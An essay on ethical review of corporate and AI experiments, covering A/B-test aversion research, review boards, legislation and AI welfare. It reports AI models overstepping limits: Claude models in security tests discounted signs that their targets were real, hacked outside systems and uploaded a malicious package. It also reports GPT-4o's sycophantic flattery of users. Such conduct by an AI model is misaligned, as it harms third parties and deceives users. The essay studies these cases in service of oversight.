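Companies routinely change their products without asking their users. If Facebook had decided in 2012 that gloomy posts drove people away and had hidden them from everyone, it would have needed no consent, and nobody would have learned what the change did. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and lawyer, uses the term "A/B illusion" for people's tendency to see risk in an experiment but not in an untested change that a powerful company imposes on all its users. She argues that running the experiment without consent is sometimes more ethical than relying on intuition and giving everyone the same untested version (Meyer, 2015).

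Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, tested whether people object to an experiment even when they accept both of the policies it compares. They ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, a hospital director wants to reduce infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some participants read that the director would print the precautions on doctors' badges, others that the director would put up posters, and others that the director would randomly assign patients to one or the other. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the appropriateness of the badges 3.9 on average, the posters 4.4 and the experiment 2.7. In the four experiments where the researchers coded people's comments, 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than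 1% of those who read about a policy for everyone made that complaint, though nobody had asked for consent there either.

In *Critical Condition*, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) ran six studies of corporate experiments and reached the opposite conclusion. Participants accepted an experiment when they accepted every policy in it, even if the experiment involved deception and no consent. When they disliked one of the policies, they also disliked the experiment, but less than they disliked the policy.

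In *Experimentation Aversion*, the same three researchers (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) also describe a statistical problem in the earlier work. In their example, 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each bad for 30% of people, but an experiment that might serve either is bad for 60%, even though nobody objects to experiments themselves. The right comparison is therefore between each person's view of the experiment and the same person's view of the policy they like less. When the researchers estimated this from the published data for seven scenarios, the aversion to experiments disappeared.

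Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, asked 1,955 people to rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, the experiment scored lower on average than the policy each person liked less. About a quarter of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy. But 37% ranked the experiment best, so the public seems to be divided rather than hostile. Later replications have not settled how general this aversion to experiments is. Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis (2023) reproduced it when they repeated an original study, but concluded from six modified versions that it does not generalize. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the modified versions changed too many things at once to support that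 conclusion.

Some people probably dislike experiments as such, though fewer than the first study suggested. That question matters less for Facebook, where the two camps could agree on what went wrong. Simonsohn told Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?* that users would have objected even more if Facebook had pushed sad posts to everyone. Meyer's defense is strongest when a company would be willing to give either version to all its users, and much weaker when one version exists only to see whether it makes people feel worse.

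### Chatbots that users like too much

An A/B test also has to measure the right thing. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, endorsed bad ideas and encouraged angry or impulsive ones. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks OpenAI ran before the launch. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users in A/B tests seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific evaluation for sycophancy and went ahead. The company later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to stop a launch, even when test results look good.

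The company did all of this review internally. A board for experiments might not have done better, because the A/B test reached few people and the launch reached hundreds of millions. Meyer's point applies here too, since a rule that covers experiments but not launches would have regulated the smaller risk. A good reviewer might still have asked how the test would detect harm in a user who was enjoying the conversation.

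OpenAI took a different approach to a study with the MIT Media Lab that came out a month earlier. An IRB approved the trial, and the participants agreed to take part. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialized less with other people. The researchers did not randomize how long people used it, so lonely people may simply have chatted more.

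The trial used volunteers to study the kind of harm that the A/B tests for the GPT-4o update missed. But it took weeks, which is too long for an update that OpenAI planned to release in a few days.

### Who should review company experiments?

A year before the Facebook scandal, the law professor Ryan Calo suggested in *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013) that companies set up small internal committees, with members from different fields, to check studies of consumers against principles agreed in advance. Calo presented this as a thought experiment, and it never became law.

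Facebook built something similar after the scandal. In October 2014 it announced extra review for research on sensitive subjects or particular groups of people. Two employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, described the system in *Evolving the IRB* (2016). Managers with relevant expertise screened proposals and could send difficult ones to a standing group of five employees. The process is quick and the reviewers understand the product, but they work for the company whose research they are judging.

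Other companies have brought in outsiders but given them little power. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an AI ethics board that voted in 2022 against a trial of Taser-armed drones. The chief executive announced plans for such drones anyway after a school shooting in Texas, and nine of the 12 members resigned. Axon then paused the project. The board influenced the company mainly by resigning publicly, a step those members could not repeat. OpenAI's expert council on well-being, set up in October 2025, is also advisory.

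US senators have tried to make review compulsory through the Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act. The bill was limited to platforms with more than 100 million monthly users, so it would have covered Facebook but not Koko (Warner, 2019). It would have required notice and consent for any "behavioral or psychological experiment", including A/B tests (*The Patterns of Digital Deception*, 2024). Under the 2019 text, accepting a general service agreement does not count as consent. The text also requires each platform to set up a review board that can reject experiments. The platform would choose the board's members but would have to register them and their conflicts of interest with the Federal Trade Commission. Senators reintroduced the bill in 2021 and 2023, but Congress never passed it.

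The EU's AI Act gives oversight to a public authority instead of a board. Article 60 applies when a company wants to test certain "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, on real people before the systems go on the market. The company must send its plan to a national regulator. If the regulator does not answer within 30 days, the company can generally begin. A test may last six months and can be extended once for up to six more. Article 61 requires informed consent, which the company must date and document, and participants can leave at any time. Law enforcement tests do not require consent if asking for it would prevent the test.

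Amendments in 2026 postponed the main duties for these high-risk uses from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. Articles 60 and 61, which are in a different chapter, seem to have kept the earlier date. They would not have applied to most of the cases above, because an ordinary chatbot or news feed is not on the high-risk list.

| Remedy | Who reviews | What triggers review | Can it stop a study? | What becomes public |
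|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calo's boards | Company committee with varied training | Research on consumers | As the company decides | Left open |
| Facebook's system | Managers, then five employees | Sensitive research | Yes, under company policy | The process, not the decisions |
| Axon's ethics board | Outside experts | Products the company brings to it | No | The board's own reports |
| DETOUR Act (2019 text) | Board that the platform appoints | Any behavioral experiment on a very large platform | Yes, by law | Regular disclosure of experiments |
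| EU AI Act | National regulator | Real-world tests of listed high-risk systems | Yes, by law | Test registration, only if the company agrees |

The DETOUR bill would have covered the most experiments, and probably too many. A large platform may run thousands of tests a year, and asking for consent to each would teach users to click "agree" without reading. A better approach would let routine tests through under standing rules and send a board any test that deceives people, tries to change their mood or beliefs, or involves people in distress. Some board members should come from outside the company, and the company should not be able to overrule a rejection.

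Companies can fairly object that this would slow them down, though a delay would have done little harm in the best-known cases. Facebook ran its experiment in January 2012, and the journal did not receive the paper until October 2013. Koko could have waited a few weeks for an answer. OpenAI was in more of a hurry, but its testers had raised doubts before the launch, so it mainly lacked someone with the authority to act on them.

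Trade secrets are a weaker objection, since drug companies routinely show confidential plans to outside boards. The bigger problem is that the current system rewards secrecy. Facebook and Koko got into trouble because they told people what they had done, and Simonsohn says that several companies stopped working with academics on experiments after the Facebook backlash. If every large company had to publish a short description of its sensitive experiments, perhaps after a six-month delay to protect its plans, keeping quiet would no longer be the safest choice.

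## Review for dangers to outsiders and to AI systems themselves

The people at risk in the cases so far were mostly participants or users, but a lot of AI research has neither. For example, a team that measures whether a model can break into computers needs no volunteers, and the people harmed if the work went wrong may never have heard of it.

The Common Rule's clause on long-range effects keeps a board from counting later uses of a study's results among its risks, but the board may count the importance of those results in the study's favor. PRIM&R, a professional association for research ethics, gives an example in *AI and the “downstream” risks of research*. A 2017 study claimed to recognize sexual orientation from photographs of faces, and critics worried about what repressive governments might do with such a tool. A board reviewing a study like this could not weigh that danger against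 its scientific value.

The clause has a sensible purpose. Nobody is very good at predicting how people will use a result, and boards have rejected proposals because they disliked what the findings might show. Without the clause, boards could more easily justify rejecting more proposals for that reason.

Outsiders can also get hurt while a study is running, and the clause does not cover that. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* comes from the expert committee that advised the Office for Human Research Protections until 2025. It points out that the main part of the Common Rule barely mentions people who are not subjects, outside the requirement to report unexpected problems that put "subjects or others" at risk. The committee still thought researchers have a duty to consider these people, and said boards regularly do so.

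Most AI research never reaches the board, though, because a study of an algorithm usually has no human subject. Deleting the clause would therefore matter mainly for studies that boards already review, such as those that use identifiable medical records. *Big Health Data Research and Group Harm* examines whether the current regulations prevent a full review of such work when it could harm whole groups of people.

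### Reviewing effects on society

Computer security researchers had to consider risks to outsiders before AI researchers did. Someone who studies a network of hijacked computers may affect thousands of owners who never joined a study. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report, a guide to ethics in research on computers and networks. It keeps the three Belmont principles and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest, under which researchers should check that their work is legal, be open about their methods and answer for the results. Researchers should also work out who could be affected, including people they are not studying. The report is only guidance and did not create any review boards.

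Stanford University found a way to make review compulsory without a new law. An institute there that funds AI research agreed not to release grant money until the applicants had completed an Ethics and Society Review. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, describe the steps:

1. Applicants attach a statement of at least a page to their proposal. It covers the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and what the team will do about them.
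2. The institute chooses the proposals that it wants to fund on merit.
3. At least two faculty members from different fields read each of these proposals, comment on it and score their level of concern from 1 to 5.
4. The panel clears the proposal or asks the applicants to respond, sometimes more than once.
5. The panel makes a recommendation, and the institute takes the final decision.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked for a response from all six of the large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones, and it eventually supported all 41 proposals. For 26 of the small projects, panelists raised an issue the applicants had not mentioned.

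Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey. Of the respondents, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again, though some only if they had to. Four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a specific change they had made. One said the team might rebuild its whole project around privacy.

These are good results for about a page of extra writing, but the researchers were judging the effect on themselves, and a few had applied to the program because of the review. The panel could also be lenient about misuse. One team proposed remote-sensing models for sustainability work and admitted that authoritarian states could use them for mass surveillance, but argued that such states already had the resources to build their own. Panelists replied that naming the danger did nothing to prevent it, made some suggestions and cleared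 the project without requiring an answer. That may have been reasonable, but such a review would be a weak check on a project whose main product is a dangerous capability.

Conferences also ask about harm, but later in the research process. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has authors fill in a checklist about their paper, including its possible harms to society. Bernstein and colleagues object that such requirements apply only at the end of the research, when the team has already settled on its data and methods. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026), for example, includes the 2026 checklist with a study of 4,134 chatbot replies that had already been collected and scored. A departmental ethics committee had approved the part of the work that used paid raters. This project doesn't look dangerous, but if a project did produce a dangerous model, the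 model would already exist by the time anyone read the checklist, and reviewers would depend largely on what its makers chose to tell them.

### Dangerous capabilities

Jordan (2019) complained in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* that many people had called for AI review boards but had not designed one. Jordan's design takes its structure from the institutional biosafety committee, the local body that reviews work with engineered genetic material. It adds features of the boards that review research on humans and animals, and gives riskier projects closer review.

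A biosafety committee is a better starting point than the IRB for overseeing dangerous AI research. It mainly protects people who are not research subjects, such as laboratory staff and neighbors, by asking what could escape and what would stop it. The comparison is weaker for sorting projects by risk, because biologists usually know which organism they are working with, whereas AI testers may not know what a new model can do until they have tested it. A committee reviewing AI research would therefore have to choose precautions to suit the worst plausible result.

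Some accidents in 2026 make this less hypothetical. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) discusses four incidents in which the AI company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned but found no attempt to conceal it. CNN covered a similar case at Meta in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026).

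The long-range effects clause would have been irrelevant here, because the harm came from the tests themselves. An IRB would not have reviewed them anyway, since they had no human subjects. A board that followed the Menlo Report might have asked:

- If the isolation fails, whom could the model reach? The answer includes the owners of any connected system and everyone who downloads from a public repository.
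- Who has confirmed that the test environment is cut off from the internet, and is it someone other than the person who built it?
- What will the model do if it finds signs that a target is real, and has anyone tried this?
- Would the same actions be legal against a real system, and who is responsible if they happen?
- Who is watching the test, who can stop it, and who will tell the victims?

The second question would probably have helped most, but only if the board had required more than a written answer. The testers presumably believed that their environment was isolated and would have written that in their protocol. Somebody needed to check the live connection shortly before each run, which is closer to a laboratory safety inspection than to the paperwork an IRB mostly handles.

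Companies can fairly object that such boards would let outsiders learn what their unreleased models can do, and that a detailed plan for a dangerous test could help an attacker. A small group of vetted reviewers would limit these risks, and the company could still publish that a review took place and what the board decided. Finding the reviewers is harder, because many of the people who understand these tests work for the companies that run them or for a competitor. Boards could partly solve this by bringing them in as advisers without a vote, as IRBs can.

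Delay may be the most serious drawback. A board that meets once a month could hold up a safety test until after the release that the test was supposed to inform. A rule that sends dangerous experiments to a board would also burden safety teams the most, because they test dangerous capabilities on purpose, while a team that makes a model better at everything might never have to apply.

A board could avoid much of this by approving a type of test once, along with its precautions, and reviewing it again only when something important changes, such as the model's internet access or a large jump in its abilities. Scrutiny should depend on what the experiment can reach. Whatever the team's motives, a test on an isolated machine needs less scrutiny than one on a network connected to the outside.

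### Could an AI system be a research subject?

Some philosophers would also review research for harm to the AI systems themselves. In The Next Web's *Here's why AI deserves the same rights as animals* (2019), John Basl and Eric Schwitzgebel argued that researchers would probably create an AI with the mind of a mouse or a dog before one with the mind of a person. If such a system could suffer, it might have no way to say so. Basl and Schwitzgebel proposed oversight committees of AI designers, consciousness scientists, ethicists and members of the public, modeled on the committees for animal and stem-cell research. They expected these committees to approve all the AI research of the time, but they wanted protections for AI to come before serious abuses, unlike those for human and animal subjects.

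Basl and Schwitzgebel were thinking of an AI that could not explain itself. LLMs can talk, but what they say about their feelings is limited evidence because they learned from human writing how people describe feelings. A model's answer when asked to take part in an experiment is also hard to interpret. It may agree only because its developers trained it to cooperate, or refuse because of a safety filter.

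Wolfson (2026) argues in *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* that researchers can't know whether a system is able to consent until they have tested it for consciousness, but they need its consent first if the test might hurt it. Wolfson proposes sorting systems by their behavior instead. Those that show signs of distress or preference would get an independent advocate, whatever they say about taking part, and researchers would stop at once if a system's refusals began to look like real decisions.

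Wolfson gives particular weight to distress that appears when a system has no input. This test suits LLMs poorly because they produce nothing until a program gives them text.

The Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC), which reviews animal research in the United States, avoids the circle because it doesn't need the subject's consent. It makes the researcher justify the harm and keep it small. Researchers often find these committees burdensome, and many ethicists find them too permissive, so an AI version could inherit both faults. The usual standard is replacement, reduction and refinement. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, suggest that AI researchers consider it too. For an AI experiment, it could mean the following:

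- **Replacement:** use a simpler model that is less likely to be conscious, or reanalyze old transcripts.
- **Reduction:** run fewer copies of the model, for less time.
- **Refinement:** use the mildest unpleasant treatment that will answer the question, and let the model get away from it.

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, had to consider most of these issues without a committee. They let Claude models explore four virtual rooms full of letters. One room held topics the model had said it liked, and the others held coding problems, dull tasks and harsh criticism of the model. When no costs or rewards applied, Claude Opus 4 chose its favorite topics 42% of the time. That share fell to 33% when the room of criticism offered ten times the reward of the favorite room.

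Tagliabue and Dung considered dropping the criticism but decided that they could not study the trade-off without it. They ran pilot tests to find the least harsh tone that still had an effect, and the model could always stay out of the room. This was refinement, though they didn't call it that. A committee might also have asked how many sessions they needed, and the committee would have made the decision instead of the two people who wanted the results.

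The committee would have struggled with some of the other questions. It isn't clear whether one model run in a thousand separate conversations is one subject or a thousand, so nobody knows what to reduce. Refinement requires a way to tell how bad an experience is. When Tagliabue and Dung gave the models a questionnaire about well-being, irrelevant changes to the prompts moved the scores. A variation with flower emojis raised Opus 4's average from about 178 to 199. A committee that relied on such scores could mistake a change in the prompt for a change in welfare.

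Butlin and Lappas address whole organizations, including AI companies that have no interest in consciousness but might create it by accident. They want these organizations to commit publicly to five principles. In short, an organization should:

1. give priority to research that helps prevent the mistreatment of conscious AI;
2. build conscious systems only if this serves such research and the organization limits their suffering;
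3. advance in small steps and consult outside experts along the way;
4. share what it learns, but keep the technical details from people who might misuse them;
5. avoid confident claims in either direction about whether its systems are conscious.

The third principle comes closest to a review board, but its experts would only advise, and the commitments are voluntary. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger would go further and stop research on AI consciousness. Butlin and Lappas disagree, because companies could still create conscious systems by accident and would then know less about how to treat them.

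### Deception in safety tests

Consent is especially difficult in safety research because a tester who wants to see how a model behaves without any sign that it is being watched can't announce the test. The tester could still debrief the model afterward, as researchers do with people they have deceived, by telling it that any threats in the scenario were invented. This would take almost no effort, but it might not achieve much if the conversation then ends and the model remembers none of it.

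Another option is a refusal budget, which would let a model decline a small share of experiments, perhaps 1%. This makes sense if most of the suffering comes from a few experiments that researchers can do without. But a model that is concealing something would refuse the tests most likely to expose it.

Monitoring looks more practical. Software could check for signs of distress or requests to stop, and alert a person who decides whether to continue. The model would not have to be told about the test and could not veto it. Monitoring would still have the measurement problem that Tagliabue and Dung encountered.

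A committee could require testers to verify that an environment is simulated before they tell a model that it is. Anthropic's testers mistakenly told a model that the real world was a simulation, and testers have no good reason to do this. The rule would therefore interfere very little with safety tests, whereas a ban on all deception would ruin many of them, because testers often need a model to believe that a simulation is real. The rule would also protect outsiders whether or not the model has any welfare to protect.

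### The case that models need no protection yet

The philosopher Gary Comstock, who works on animal ethics, argued in July 2026 that Claude does not need a review board because a system that can't feel anything can't be hurt. *Does Claude Need Review Board Protection?*, published on the Blog of the APA, lists five capacities of animals such as dogs and pigs: a unified point of view, a short span of memory and anticipation, concepts, causal reasoning, and the ability to feel pleasure, pain and basic emotions. Comstock thinks that Claude has the first four but lacks the fifth, because feelings, as far as anyone knows, depend on the chemistry of a living body.

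Comstock considers the objection that feeling might evolve by more than one route, since eyes evolved several times in different ways. Comstock replies that eyes collect information about the outside world, which many kinds of machinery can do, whereas pain and hunger signal the state of an organism's own body, which it must keep alive. On this view, a system with no such body has no bodily state for pain or hunger to signal.

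This is a plausible account of why animals feel pain, but it doesn't show that feeling can't arise in other ways. Comstock calls the view "a considered hunch rather than a proof". Butlin and Lappas also see little reason to think that any existing AI system is conscious, but they report wide disagreement about whether future systems could be. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that anything without life can be conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers has estimated at least a 25% chance that today's LLMs will have conscious successors within a decade. Because experts disagree so much, requiring a full committee to review every experiment on a model would be excessive. But asking the three animal-research questions about the few studies designed to cause distress would take little effort.

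Comstock also suggests that an AI able to feel would probably be far more capable than people, and so would not need a board to protect it. That doesn't follow, because people who control the computers a system runs on can pause, copy, alter or delete it, however intelligent it is.
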